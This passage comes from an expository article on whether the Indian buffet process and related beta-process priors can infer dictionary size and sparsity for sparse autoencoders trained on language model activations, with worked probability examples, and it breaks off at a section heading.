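# The Indian buffet process as a prior for the number of interpretable features in sparse autoencoders of language models

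## Sparse autoencoders and the two numbers they leave open

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts that a person can interpret. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. The person who trains the autoencoder currently chooses two numbers, the length of the list and how many items go into each sum. Statisticians face the same problem with other kinds of data, and some use a probability model that treats both numbers as random and infers them partly from the data. The best known of these models is the Indian buffet process, which puts no upper limit on the length of the list. Whether it suits language models is an open question. As of December 2026, no published sparse autoencoder trained on a language model's internal states appears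 to use it.

### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per number. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, each activation has 768 numbers.

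Interpreting an activation one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

An alternative is to look at directions in the space instead of single entries. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the model is thought to represent, and researchers assume that each feature has its own direction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A direction can have nonzero values in many entries, so one neuron can contribute to many features.

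There may also be more features than entries. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, named this arrangement superposition. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more features than that, their directions can't all be perpendicular. The arrangement can still work because few features are present at any one time. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. The first feature adds 1 to the number when it is present, and the second subtracts 1. A positive result then means the first feature is present, a negative result means the second is, and zero means neither is. This reading is wrong only when both are present and cancel. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, that happens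 with probability p², or one input in 400 for p = 0.05.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the same trade-off with colours. They place red, green and blue at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, so that three features share two dimensions. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so a dark red (one third red alone) lands on the same point as a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue). If each colour can contain at most two of the three ingredients, every point represents exactly one colour, and this sparsity makes up for the missing dimension.

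These constructions are theoretical. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated the effect in trained toy networks, but warned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons are not conclusive evidence of superposition either. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along two neurons, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular and nothing is in superposition. So nobody can count a model's features by looking at its neurons.

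### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes superposition as its premise and tries to recover the feature directions from a large sample of activations. Write x for one activation. The autoencoder has m units, called latents, and each latent i has its own direction vᵢ in activation space. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, an encoder first computes one number for every latent:

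z = ReLU(W(x − b) + e)

Here W is a matrix with one row per latent, b and e are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each row of W works as a detector. Where the detector's output is positive, the latent is active on that token and zᵢ gives its strength; everywhere else zᵢ is exactly zero. A decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their strengths:

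x̂ = b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ

The result x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts W, the offsets and the directions to make the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² small on average over a sample, which here contained 8 billion activations. The directions form the dictionary, and m is the dictionary size. A latent is part of the autoencoder and need not match a feature, which is a supposed property of the input. A latent may capture one feature, part of one, or a blend of several.

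Nothing so far keeps the number of active latents low. One remedy is the L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the strengths to the training loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

Roughly, a latent now stays active only where it lowers the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used this loss in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, one of the early applications of sparse autoencoders to language models. They hold every direction at length one because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths to match, without turning any latents off.

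The L1 penalty lowers the strengths of latents that ought to be active, and it controls the number of active latents only indirectly, through λ, which the experimenter has to tune by trial. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid both problems with an older method called TopK. Their encoder keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the squared error alone.

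L0 is the number of latents active on a token, or the average of that number over tokens. Under TopK, L0 equals k on every token, regardless of how much information the token carries. Gao and colleagues call this "likely suboptimal", and later designs let the number vary with the input.

Some latents stop activating during training and never recover, so dictionary size can exceed the number of latents in use. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of latents die. With a better starting point for the encoder and an extra loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, only 7% were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations. The number of surviving latents therefore depends on the training method as well as the data, and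 can't simply be treated as an estimate of how many features the data contain.

### Why reconstruction error cannot choose

In practice the choices range widely. Bricken and colleagues decomposed one layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on a small Qwen3 model from Alibaba, with L0 targets of 80 and 160. They found that L0 had only a limited effect on the share of variance the dictionaries explained, which suggests that reconstruction error is a weak guide to choosing L0. A higher L0 did, however, help the language model work normally on the reconstructed activations.

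An autoencoder can score perfectly on both of the usual measures, reconstruction error and L0, and still explain nothing. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an autoencoder with infinitely many latents, only one of which is active at a time. If the latents' directions fill the space densely, some latent points exactly at any given activation and reproduces it alone, so the error is zero and L0 is 1. But this autoencoder amounts to a list of all possible activations, in which no latent picks out anything that different tokens have in common. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of dimensions, because the code can then copy the activation.

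Less extreme dictionaries have a version of the same problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) considers an example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one per colour and one per shape, describes a blue square with two active latents, while a dictionary of nine, one per combination, uses only one. Both reconstruct the data perfectly, and a sparsity penalty favours the dictionary of nine, although most people would say there are six features. More generally, *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) shows that giving the conjunction of two features its own latent lowers average L0 by exactly the probability that the two occur together, without increasing reconstruction error.

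Something similar happens in trained dictionaries. A latent for base64 text (data encoded as letters and digits) can split, in a larger dictionary, into separate latents for the letters, the digits and encoded ASCII. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies of this kind, so the split is poor evidence about the underlying network.

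L0 is still hard to choose when the dictionary size is fixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 are active on average, and trained autoencoders with 50 latents on them. With L0 set to 11, training recovered the features. With L0 set to 5, it produced latents that blend features which tend to occur together. The blended dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct dictionary held to the same L0, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would have selected the wrong one. The true features of real models are unknown, so there they had to use a proxy and measured how well a few latents classify texts. Classification performance on Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b peaked at an L0 of around 200, while many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

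So some further criterion has to come in. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose the number of bits needed to transmit the code for one token, which is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ m)

where B is the number of bits spent on each strength and log₂ m is the cost of saying which latent is meant. For a public GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and B = 7, this gives 1,405 bits, against 5,376 for sending all 768 entries directly. A dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens comes to about 2,006 bits. (The paper prints 13,993, which is the product of the two terms in the bracket where the formula has their sum.) The comparison flatters the trained dictionary somewhat, because its reconstruction is imperfect and the other two codes are exact.

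The formula does give a trade-off between dictionary size and L0. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active latent, so in the GPT-2 example it reduces the total number of bits only if L0 drops from 65 to 62 or lower at the same error. It is less certain that fewer bits mean more interpretable latents. Bricken and colleagues had earlier tried to guide their training by a measure of total information, but gave it up because it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed to them.

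### The autoencoder as a table, and a prior over tables

For counting, which latents are active on each token matters more than how strongly they activate. A table can record this with a row for each token and a column for each latent, with a 1 where the latent is active and a 0 where it is not. The invented example below has four tokens and five latents, each labelled by what it seems to respond to.

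| Token | Country | Noun | Starts with C | Verb | (no label) | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Peru | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| cat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| sing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokens on which active | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |

The row totals are the L0 of each token, and they average 2. Each column total is the number of tokens that activate that latent. The dictionary size is the number of columns, five, but these tokens use only four of them. If the last column stayed empty for 10 million rows, its latent would count as dead. TopK with k = 2 would force every row to total 2, taking a latent away from "Canada" and adding one to "sing". Real tables are far emptier. In the GPT-2 dictionary above, each row has 65 ones among 25,000 columns, or about a quarter of one percent.

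Statisticians call such a table a feature allocation, and they have long studied the case where the number of columns is unknown. In *The Indian Buffet Process*, Griffiths and Ghahramani (2011) treat determining the amount of hidden structure in data as one of the key problems of learning without labels. The usual approach is to fit models of several sizes and keep the one that performs best. Griffiths and Ghahramani instead assume that the number of features is unbounded and that any finite set of objects displays only some of them.

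That assumption takes the form of a prior, a probability distribution over tables that one writes down before seeing the data. The table above is one of 2²⁰, or about a million, possible tables of its size, and a prior gives each of them a probability. A very crude prior would make every cell a 1 with probability 0.4, independently of the rest. It gives this table, with its eight ones and twelve zeros, a probability of 0.4⁸ × 0.6¹², which is about 500 times what it would get if the chance of a 1 were 0.1. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the evidence. If Z is the table and X the collection of activations,

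P(Z | X) ∝ P(X | Z) × P(Z)

P(X | Z) is large when the table Z allows a good reconstruction of the data X, and P(Z) is large when the table is plausible under the prior.

The second factor, the prior, can penalize a dictionary that reconstruction error would favor. In the extreme dictionary of Gao and colleagues, the table has a single 1 in each row and a new column for every token, unless an activation recurs. This table fits perfectly but has a tiny probability under any prior that favors sharing latents across tokens. The crude prior of the last paragraph excluded it by fixing the number of columns at five. A prior without that limit can compare tables of different widths. *Indian Buffet Process Deep Generative Models for Semi-Supervised Classification* (2014) describes the Indian buffet process as attractive because it lets one infer at the same time which features influence the observations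 and how many features there are, with a finite number in any finite data set and room for more as data arrive.

Image processing offers a precedent. *Bayesian Nonparametric Dictionary Learning for Compressed Sensing MRI* (Huang, Paisley and colleagues, 2013) used a closely related prior to learn a dictionary for small patches of an image. In a test on a noisy picture cut into patches of 6 by 6 pixels, the model could use up to 108 dictionary elements. It used fewer than 100, many of them very rarely, and used different numbers per patch depending on the patch's complexity. K-SVD, a standard method included for comparison, uses every element it is given. Huang and colleagues still had to choose the ceiling of 108, which they meant to be too high to matter, and the prior's own settings, which they put at 1 for this test. Those settings determine how many elements to expect before seeing the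 picture, and the patches can then raise or lower the count.

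## The Indian buffet process and the beta-Bernoulli model

The Indian buffet process starts from a model of a table with a fixed number of columns and then removes the limit on that number. The rows are items, such as tokens. In this literature, a feature is a column, whether or not it matches a meaningful property of the items.

### A model with K features

Suppose first that there are K features. Each feature k has its own probability πₖ, and every item has the feature with that probability, independently of all other items and features. Since nobody knows the probabilities in advance, they need a distribution too. Griffiths and Ghahramani use

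πₖ ~ Beta(α/K, 1)

Zᵢₖ ~ Bernoulli(πₖ)

The first line draws πₖ from a beta distribution, one of a standard family of distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1. With these settings, the probability that πₖ is less than x is x^(α/K). The second line sets the cell for item i and feature k to 1 with probability πₖ and to 0 otherwise. Together the two lines make up the beta-Bernoulli model.

When K is large, the exponent α/K is small and most features are extremely rare. With α = 2 and K = 100, on average about 76 of the 100 features have a probability below one in a million, and only four or five have a probability above 0.1. A feature's mean probability is (α/K)/(1 + α/K), so the expected number of features per item is α/(1 + α/K), or 1.96 in this example. If K rises to 10,000, the expected number per item is almost exactly 2, and the number of features with a probability above 0.1 stays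 between four and five. Nearly all the added features are so rare that no item in a data set of ordinary size would have them, so K can go to infinity without filling the table with ones.

Nobody observes πₖ, but one can remove it by averaging over all its possible values, which statisticians call integrating it out. For a column with m ones among N items, the result is

P(column) = (α/K) · Γ(m + α/K) · Γ(N − m + 1) / Γ(N + 1 + α/K)

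where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions (for a whole number n, Γ(n) = (n − 1)!). Multiplying over the K columns gives the probability of the table. Only the column totals enter the formula, so listing the items in a different order changes nothing. Statisticians call such a model exchangeable, an assumption that running text does not obviously satisfy.

After the averaging, items carry information about one another. If m of the first i − 1 items have a feature, item i has it with probability

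(m + α/K) / (i + α/K)

With α = 2 and K = 100, the first item has any given feature with probability 0.02. If it does, the probability for the second item rises to just over 0.5, because one occurrence is strong evidence that the feature isn't very rare. Otherwise, the probability falls to 0.01.

### Why the columns have no order

Taking K to infinity is a technical problem because the probability of any particular table shrinks to zero. For example, if a single item has exactly one feature, the 1 could be in any of K columns, and for large K each of those K tables has a probability of about (α/K)e^(−α). Their total probability approaches αe^(−α) even though each one's probability goes to zero.

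The solution is to treat tables that differ only in the order of their columns as the same table. This loses nothing of interest because the order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, and shuffling the columns along with their directions doesn't change the reconstruction. To pick one representative of each group, Griffiths and Ghahramani read each column as a binary number, with the top row as the leading digit, and sort the columns from largest to smallest. In the earlier table of Canada, Peru, cat and sing, the "noun" column is 1110 and the "country" column is 1100, so "noun" would come first.

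Adding up the probabilities of all orderings and letting K go to infinity gives the Indian buffet process:

P([Z]) = (α^K₊ / ∏ₕ Kₕ!) · exp(−αH_N) · ∏ₖ (N − mₖ)! (mₖ − 1)! / N!

The brackets around Z mean that column order is ignored. K₊ is the number of columns with at least one 1, mₖ is the number of 1s in column k, and H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Kₕ counts the columns that share the same pattern h of zeros and ones, and its factorial is needed because swapping identical columns leaves the table unchanged.

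The prior strongly favors sharing latents across tokens. Suppose 100 tokens have one active latent each and α = 1. The last product in the formula above is 1/100 if all the tokens share one latent, and (1/100)¹⁰⁰ if each token has its own. The other factors are equal, so the first table is 10¹⁹⁸ times as probable as the second, although both have an L0 of 1. The second table is a small version of the dictionary that lists every activation separately.

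### The buffet

A simple procedure generates tables with exactly these probabilities. Griffiths and Ghahramani describe it as a line of customers at an Indian buffet with an apparently endless row of dishes. The customers are items and the dishes are features.

- The first customer takes a Poisson(α) number of dishes.
- Customer i takes each dish that m earlier customers have taken with probability m/i, and then a Poisson(α/i) number of new dishes.

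Poisson(λ) is a distribution with mean λ over the whole numbers, in which n has probability λⁿe^(−λ)/n!. It arises as the number of successes in very many trials that each have a very small chance of success.

Both rules follow from the finite model. *Stick-breaking Construction for the Indian Buffet Process* (Teh, Görür and Ghahramani, 2007) gives the short version of the argument. For a dish with m > 0, the probability (m + α/K)/(i + α/K) tends to m/i as K grows. Each untouched dish has a probability of about α/(Ki), but there are nearly K of them, so the number customer i picks tends to a Poisson distribution with mean α/i.

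As an example, we can treat the tokens in the previous section's table as customers and set α = 2. Canada is first and takes three dishes ("country", "noun" and "starts with C"). The probability of taking three is 2³e^(−2)/3! = 0.180. Peru is second, and since one earlier customer has taken each dish, it takes each with probability 1/2. It takes "country" and "noun", leaves "starts with C", and takes no new dishes. Cat is third. Two customers have now taken "country" and two have taken "noun", so each has probability 2/3, while only one has taken "starts with C", which has probability 1/3. Cat takes "noun" and "starts with C" and leaves "country". Sing is fourth. It leaves "country", "noun" and "starts with C", whose probabilities are now 1/2, 3/4 and 1/2, and takes one new dish, "verb".

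| Customer | Choices among old dishes | Number of new dishes | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | none to choose from | 3 from Poisson(2): 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Peru | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125 | 0 from Poisson(1): 0.368 | 0.046 |
| cat | 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.074 | 0 from Poisson(2/3): 0.513 | 0.038 |
| sing | 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.063 | 1 from Poisson(1/2): 0.303 | 0.019 |

The product of the last column is about 6.0 × 10⁻⁶. If the same four tokens arrive in the opposite order and end up with the same features, the product is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, three times as large. The difference comes from the order of the columns and does not violate exchangeability. In the original line, Canada brings in three dishes at once, which can be ordered in 3! = 6 ways. In the reversed line, cat brings in two ("noun" and "starts with C") and no other customer brings in more than one, so there are 2 possible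 orders. Six times the first product and twice the second both equal 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, the value that the formula for P([Z]) gives directly.

Exchangeability also implies that every item has a Poisson(α) number of features, because the first customer takes a Poisson(α) number of dishes and any item could have been listed first. For example, the second customer takes each of the first customer's dishes with probability 1/2, which gives a Poisson(α/2) number of old dishes, and adds a Poisson(α/2) number of new ones, for a total that is again Poisson(α). Later customers take more old dishes and fewer new ones on average, but the average total stays at α. The number of distinct dishes across all customers keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

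### The list of probabilities behind the buffet

In the buffet, later customers copy earlier ones, which would be a strange way for tokens to get their features. The same process can be described without copying. De Finetti's theorem implies that any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if a hidden quantity were first drawn at random and every item were then drawn independently, given that quantity. Thibaux and Jordan (2007), in *Hierarchical Beta Processes and the Indian Buffet Process*, showed that for the buffet the hidden quantity is a draw from the beta process, which statisticians already used in survival analysis.

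A draw from the beta process is an infinite list of features, each with its own probability. Broderick, Jordan and Pitman (2011), in *Beta processes, stick-breaking, and power laws*, compare it to an infinite collection of coins that are drawn once and then all tossed for every item. Each coin also has a random label, which in a dictionary model can be the feature's direction in activation space.

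For the process described so far, the expected number of features with a probability between a and b is α ln(b/a). With α = 2, an average of 4.6 features have a probability between 0.1 and 1, another 4.6 between 0.01 and 0.1, and so on for each further tenfold decrease. There are infinitely many such ranges, and hence infinitely many features, but their probabilities add up to a finite number, with mean α, so each item has finitely many features.

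In this description, the Poisson(α) distribution of L0 applies to a single item before any data have been seen. Items in the same data set share one list of probabilities, so their counts vary less than Poisson(α) counts would. Half of the Poisson variance α is the spread between items in the same data set, and the other half is uncertainty about that data set's average. If α is set to 65 to match the L0 of the GPT-2 dictionary discussed earlier, the number of active latents should have a standard deviation across tokens of about 5.7, compared with 8.1 for a pure Poisson distribution and zero for TopK.

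Teh and colleagues found a simple way to generate the probabilities in decreasing order. Start with a stick of length 1 and break it at a random point, keeping a fraction ν₁ drawn from Beta(α, 1). The length that remains is the largest probability. Then break the remaining piece in the same way to get the second largest, and so on:

μ₁ = ν₁, μ₂ = ν₁ν₂, μ₃ = ν₁ν₂ν₃, …

The proof uses the finite model. Each probability is below x with chance x^(α/K), so all K of them are below x with chance x^α, which means the largest has a Beta(α, 1) distribution. Given the largest value, the others follow the same distribution rescaled to the interval from 0 to that value, so the argument can be repeated for the next largest.

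Each fraction has mean α/(1 + α), so the expected probability of the feature of rank k is (α/(1 + α))^k. With α = 2, the first three expected probabilities are 0.67, 0.44 and 0.30. With α = 65, the expected probability halves about every 45 ranks and is roughly 2 in 10 million at rank 1,000. This exponential decline is much steeper than the decline of word frequency with rank in text.

Stick-breaking is useful in computation because a program can store only the features with long sticks. Cutting off the list of features at a fixed rank is an approximation. Teh and colleagues avoid this approximation with a sampling method that chooses a new cut-off at random in each round while keeping the results exact.

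### Concentration and discount

In the model so far, α determines both the number of features per item and the number of distinct features in a data set. Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich (2006), in *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models*, considered this coupling undesirable and added a concentration parameter c. In the finite model they draw πₖ from Beta(αc/K, c), and setting c = 1 recovers the original. The first customer still takes Poisson(α) dishes, so the number of features per item does not change, but c controls how much items share features. Every customer takes the same dishes as the first when c approaches 0, and no two customers share a dish when c goes to infinity.

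Ghahramani and colleagues illustrate this with random tables of 100 items, each with α = 10 and about 1,000 ones. Their formula gives about 20 expected columns for c = 0.2, 52 for c = 1 and 157 for c = 5.

The concentration c also affects the feature probabilities. The stick-breaking construction above relies on the 1 in Beta(α/K, 1), so it works only for c = 1. *A Stick-Breaking Construction of the Beta Process* (Paisley, Zaas and colleagues, 2010) gives one that works for any c. It produces features in rounds, with a Poisson(α) number in each, and a feature from round r has an expected probability of c^(r−1)/(1 + c)^r. The expected probabilities in the first three rounds are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 with c = 1, and 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081 with c = 9. As c increases, the prior therefore shifts from a few common features, with probabilities that decline quickly, to many moderately rare ones.

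Neither α nor c produces a long tail of rare features like the tail of rare words in language. To produce one, Teh and Görür added a third parameter, the stability exponent σ, in *Indian Buffet Processes with Power-law Behavior* (2009). Later work calls it a discount. It satisfies 0 ≤ σ < 1 and is subtracted from the count of every dish already tried.

| Version | Probability that customer i takes an old dish with m takers | Mean number of new dishes for customer i |
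|---|---|---|
| α only | m/i | α/i |
| α and c | m/(c + i − 1) | αc/(c + i − 1) |
| α, c and σ | (m − σ)/(c + i − 1) | α · Γ(1 + c)Γ(i − 1 + c + σ) / (Γ(i + c)Γ(c + σ)) |

The discount σ has the largest proportional effect on rare dishes. For the fourth customer, again with α = 2 and c = 1, raising σ from 0 to 0.5 halves the probability of choosing a dish with one previous taker, from 0.25 to 0.125, but lowers the probability for a dish with three takers only from 0.75 to 0.625. The mean number of new dishes rises from 0.5 to 1.09. As more customers arrive, a few dishes become very popular, many are taken by hardly anyone, and the number of distinct dishes grows as a power of the number of customers.

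Teh and Görür tested the extra parameter on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from twenty online discussion groups. They treated posts as items and distinct words as features. The best-fitting discount σ was about 0.47, with c around 4 and α around 143. When they fixed σ at 0, the best c rose to about 26 to accommodate the rare words, and the model matched the word counts much less well. The discount made little difference to sorting posts into the right group, a task that depends largely on the common words. Accuracy was 79.9% with the discount and 78.7% without it when they trained on a fifth of the posts, and 85.5% for both when they trained on three fifths.

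The number of features per item follows a Poisson(α) distribution for any setting of the three parameters. Broderick and colleagues prove more generally that this number can't follow a power law if the feature probabilities have a finite sum. Modeling data in which a small share of tokens have vastly more features than the rest therefore requires dropping the assumption that features switch on independently with fixed probabilities.

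### From a table to data

To learn the table from data, one needs a second model that says what the data look like given the table. The simplest choice adds up directions, much as the decoder of a sparse autoencoder does:

xᵢ = Σₖ Zᵢₖ wᵢₖ vₖ + noise

Here Zᵢₖ is the table's cell for item i and feature k, wᵢₖ is the feature's strength in that item, and vₖ is the feature's direction. In the linear-Gaussian model of Griffiths and Ghahramani, all strengths equal 1, and the entries of the directions and the noise are normally distributed. One can then average over all possible directions exactly, which gives a formula for P(X | Z) that involves only the data and the table.

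That formula contains a penalty of its own for extra features. If the table has a single column with m ones, the penalty multiplies P(X | Z) by

(1 + mρ)^(−D/2)

where D is the number of dimensions and ρ is the variance of a direction's entries divided by the variance of the noise. With D = 768, m = 100 and ρ = 1, this factor is about 10⁻⁷⁷⁰, and a feature has to reduce the squared error enough to make up for it. The number of features that the model infers therefore depends on the assumed noise and the assumed size of the directions as well as on the buffet prior.

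Griffiths and Ghahramani infer the features with Gibbs sampling, which starts from an arbitrary table and updates its cells one at a time. The model has no encoder that computes an item's features in one step. If m of the other N − 1 items have the feature, the prior probability of a 1 in the cell is m/N. The sampler combines this prior with how well the data fit with and without the 1, then draws the cell's value from the resulting probabilities. It drops any column that no other item uses, and after each row it may add new columns, whose number has a Poisson(α/N) prior. The procedure is slow for large tables. A full pass over the 8 billion activations and the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues used would visit about 10¹⁵ cells.

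The sampler works well on small problems. Griffiths and Ghahramani made 100 noisy images of 6 by 6 pixels by adding up four simple shapes, each present with probability 0.5. The sampler started with one feature and soon settled on four, which closely matched the original shapes.

A second test used 100 photographs, each showing up to four objects: a $20 bill, a Klein bottle, a prehistoric handaxe and a cell phone. The sampler settled on about seven features. The four most common ones indicated perfectly which objects were in the picture, although three of them switched on when their object was absent. The other three captured small differences in the objects' positions, since a person had placed them by hand. Seven is a reasonable count of the on/off directions these pictures need, but it would mislead someone who wanted to count the objects, because the model can't identify a shifted bottle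 as the same bottle.

### Inferring the size of image dictionaries

*Nonparametric Factor Analysis with Beta Process Priors* (Paisley and Carin, 2009) introduces beta process factor analysis, a faster model of the same kind. It lets the strengths wᵢₖ vary, so the table records only which features are present. It again uses a finite K, meant to be larger than necessary, with πₖ drawn from Beta(a/K, b(K − 1)/K). For large K, b corresponds to the concentration c, and a/b is the expected number of features per item, α. Paisley and Carin replace Gibbs sampling with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior by repeated updates.

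The first test used artificial data, with 250 items in 25 dimensions generated from only seven features. The model started with 100 features and used a small subset that closely reproduced the true structure. The next test used 2,500 handwritten odd digits and again allowed 100 features. The model used fewer, and the digits shared features in a sensible way. The most common feature of the 3s was also common in the 5s, and the next most common one distinguished the two digits. One example of a 3 is a weighted sum of four features, and the sum resembles the digit better than any of the four does alone. A run took about half an hour on a 2009 desktop processor.

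Paisley and Carin do not report an exact dictionary size for the digits, but *Non-Parametric Bayesian Dictionary Learning for Sparse Image Representations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2009) reports one for photographs. It applies nearly the same model to patches of 8 by 8 pixels, with a limit of 256 dictionary elements. From 4,000 patches of 100 photographs, the model inferred a dictionary of 237 elements, which is close enough to the limit that a higher limit might have produced a larger dictionary.

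They also added noise at three strengths to one picture and used the model to remove it. The table below gives the number of elements that appeared in at least 0.1% of patches and the quality of the cleaned picture in decibels, where higher is better. K-SVD, again the method for comparison, needs the noise strength as an input.

| True noise level | Noise level the model inferred | Elements that mattered, of 256 | Quality, beta process | Quality, K-SVD told the true level | Quality, K-SVD told 30 |
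|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15.6 | 196 | 34.44 | 34.32 | 30.67 |
| 25 | 25.4 | 128 | 32.17 | 32.15 | 31.52 |
| 50 | 48.1 | 34 | 28.08 | 27.95 | 19.60 |

The beta process model did as well as K-SVD when K-SVD was given the correct noise level and much better when that level was badly wrong, and it needed no tuning between pictures. The prior's settings seem to have mattered little. Zhou and colleagues set a to K and b to an eighth of the number of patches, and report that many other values gave similar results. With their settings, the estimated frequency of an element is about eight ninths of the share of patches that use it, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the counts in the data.

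The inferred dictionary size fell from 196 to 34 although the picture was the same each time. Strong noise hides fine detail, so elements that describe it no longer improve the fit enough for the model to keep them. The inferred size therefore estimates how many elements the data can support at a given noise level. In these tests the noise was added separately, and the model could recover its level. Nobody adds noise to a language model's activations, so what a dictionary fails to reconstruct may be noise or further rare features, and the inferred number of features depends on how the dictionary model divides the two.

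## How many features the priors predict, and what trained dictionaries show

The Indian buffet process gives the number of distinct features to expect in any number of tokens before any are observed. Depending on the parameters α, c and σ, that number can be a thousand or several billion. These parameters also determine how steeply frequency falls from the most common feature to the rarest. In trained dictionaries, measured frequencies fall almost as slowly as an infinite number of features allows.

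### Adding up the new dishes

Each feature is new only once, on the first token that has it, so the expected number of distinct features after N tokens is the sum of the expected numbers of new features on tokens 1 to N.

With α alone, customer i takes α/i new dishes on average. If K is the number of distinct features, then

E[K] = α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) = αH_N ≈ α(ln N + 0.577)

For α = 50 and N = one billion tokens, the harmonic number H_N is 21.30, so the expected total is 1,065 distinct features. That is only about 21 times the number in a single token, which has about 50.

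With a concentration parameter, the mean for customer i is αc/(c + i − 1), and the sum becomes

E[K] = αc(1/c + 1/(c + 1) + … + 1/(c + N − 1)) ≈ αc ln(1 + N/c)

where the approximation is good for large c. If c = 100,000, then αc is 5 million, the logarithm is 9.21, and the total is about 46 million.

With a discount, the mean for customer i is proportional to the difference between Γ(i + c + σ)/Γ(i + c) and the same ratio for i − 1. All the intermediate terms cancel when one adds these differences up, which leaves

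E[K] = (α/σ) · [Γ(1 + c)Γ(N + c + σ) / (Γ(c + σ)Γ(N + c)) − c]

For large N this is close to

(α/σ) · [Γ(1 + c)/Γ(c + σ)] · N^σ

With α = 50, c = 1 and σ = 0.5, the factor in front of N^σ is 112.8 and N^σ is 31,623, so the expected number of features is about 3.6 million. Broderick and colleagues derive the same constant and prove that the actual number of features, not just its average, approaches this curve as N grows. They also simulated 1,000 items with α = 3, c = 1 and discounts of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, for which the formulas give about 22, 79 and 348 features. With nonzero discounts, the simulated counts rose along a straight line on logarithmic axes, as expected for a power law.

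The table below compares the three worked examples. The last two columns, computed from the same formulas, give the number of features that occur on exactly one of the billion tokens and the number of new features expected in the next billion.

| Settings, all with α = 50 | Distinct features in one billion tokens | Of these, on exactly one token | New in the next billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| α only | 1,065 | 50 | 35 |
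| c = 100,000 | 46 million | 5.0 million | 3.5 million |
| c = 1, σ = 0.5 | 3.6 million | 1.8 million | 1.5 million |

These calculations use no data, so the differences come entirely from the parameters. The total is proportional to α but is much more sensitive to σ. Raising σ from 0.5 to 0.6 in the last example increases the total from 3.6 million to 23 million.

Each set of parameters also confines the number of distinct features to a narrow range. Heaukulani and Roy (2015) point out in *Gibbs-type Indian buffet processes* that this number has a Poisson distribution, so its standard deviation is the square root of its mean, which is 33 features for the version with α alone and about 1,900 for the version with a discount. An analyst who fixed the parameters in advance would therefore be almost certain of a number that someone using other parameters would consider impossible.

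*More for less* (Masoero, Camerlenghi and colleagues, 2019), a paper on forecasting discoveries in genetics, proves that when the parameters α, c and σ are fixed, the predicted number of features still to be found depends on how many items one has seen, but not on what was in them. A billion tokens of encyclopedia text and a billion repetitions of the same word would therefore lead to the same forecast. The content of the data affects the forecast only if the analyst uses the data to estimate the parameters.

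Whether features ever run out depends on the choice of discount, σ. Heaukulani and Roy also consider negative discounts, for which the number of distinct features levels off at a finite, random total. By the formula above, the mean of that total is αc/|σ|. With α = 50, c = 1 million and σ = −1, it is 50 million, and a billion tokens would reveal nearly all of them. With c = 100,000 and no discount, the expected number after a billion tokens is similar, at 46 million, but the next billion would add about 3.5 million more, compared with about 25,000 under the finite model.

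### How frequency falls with rank

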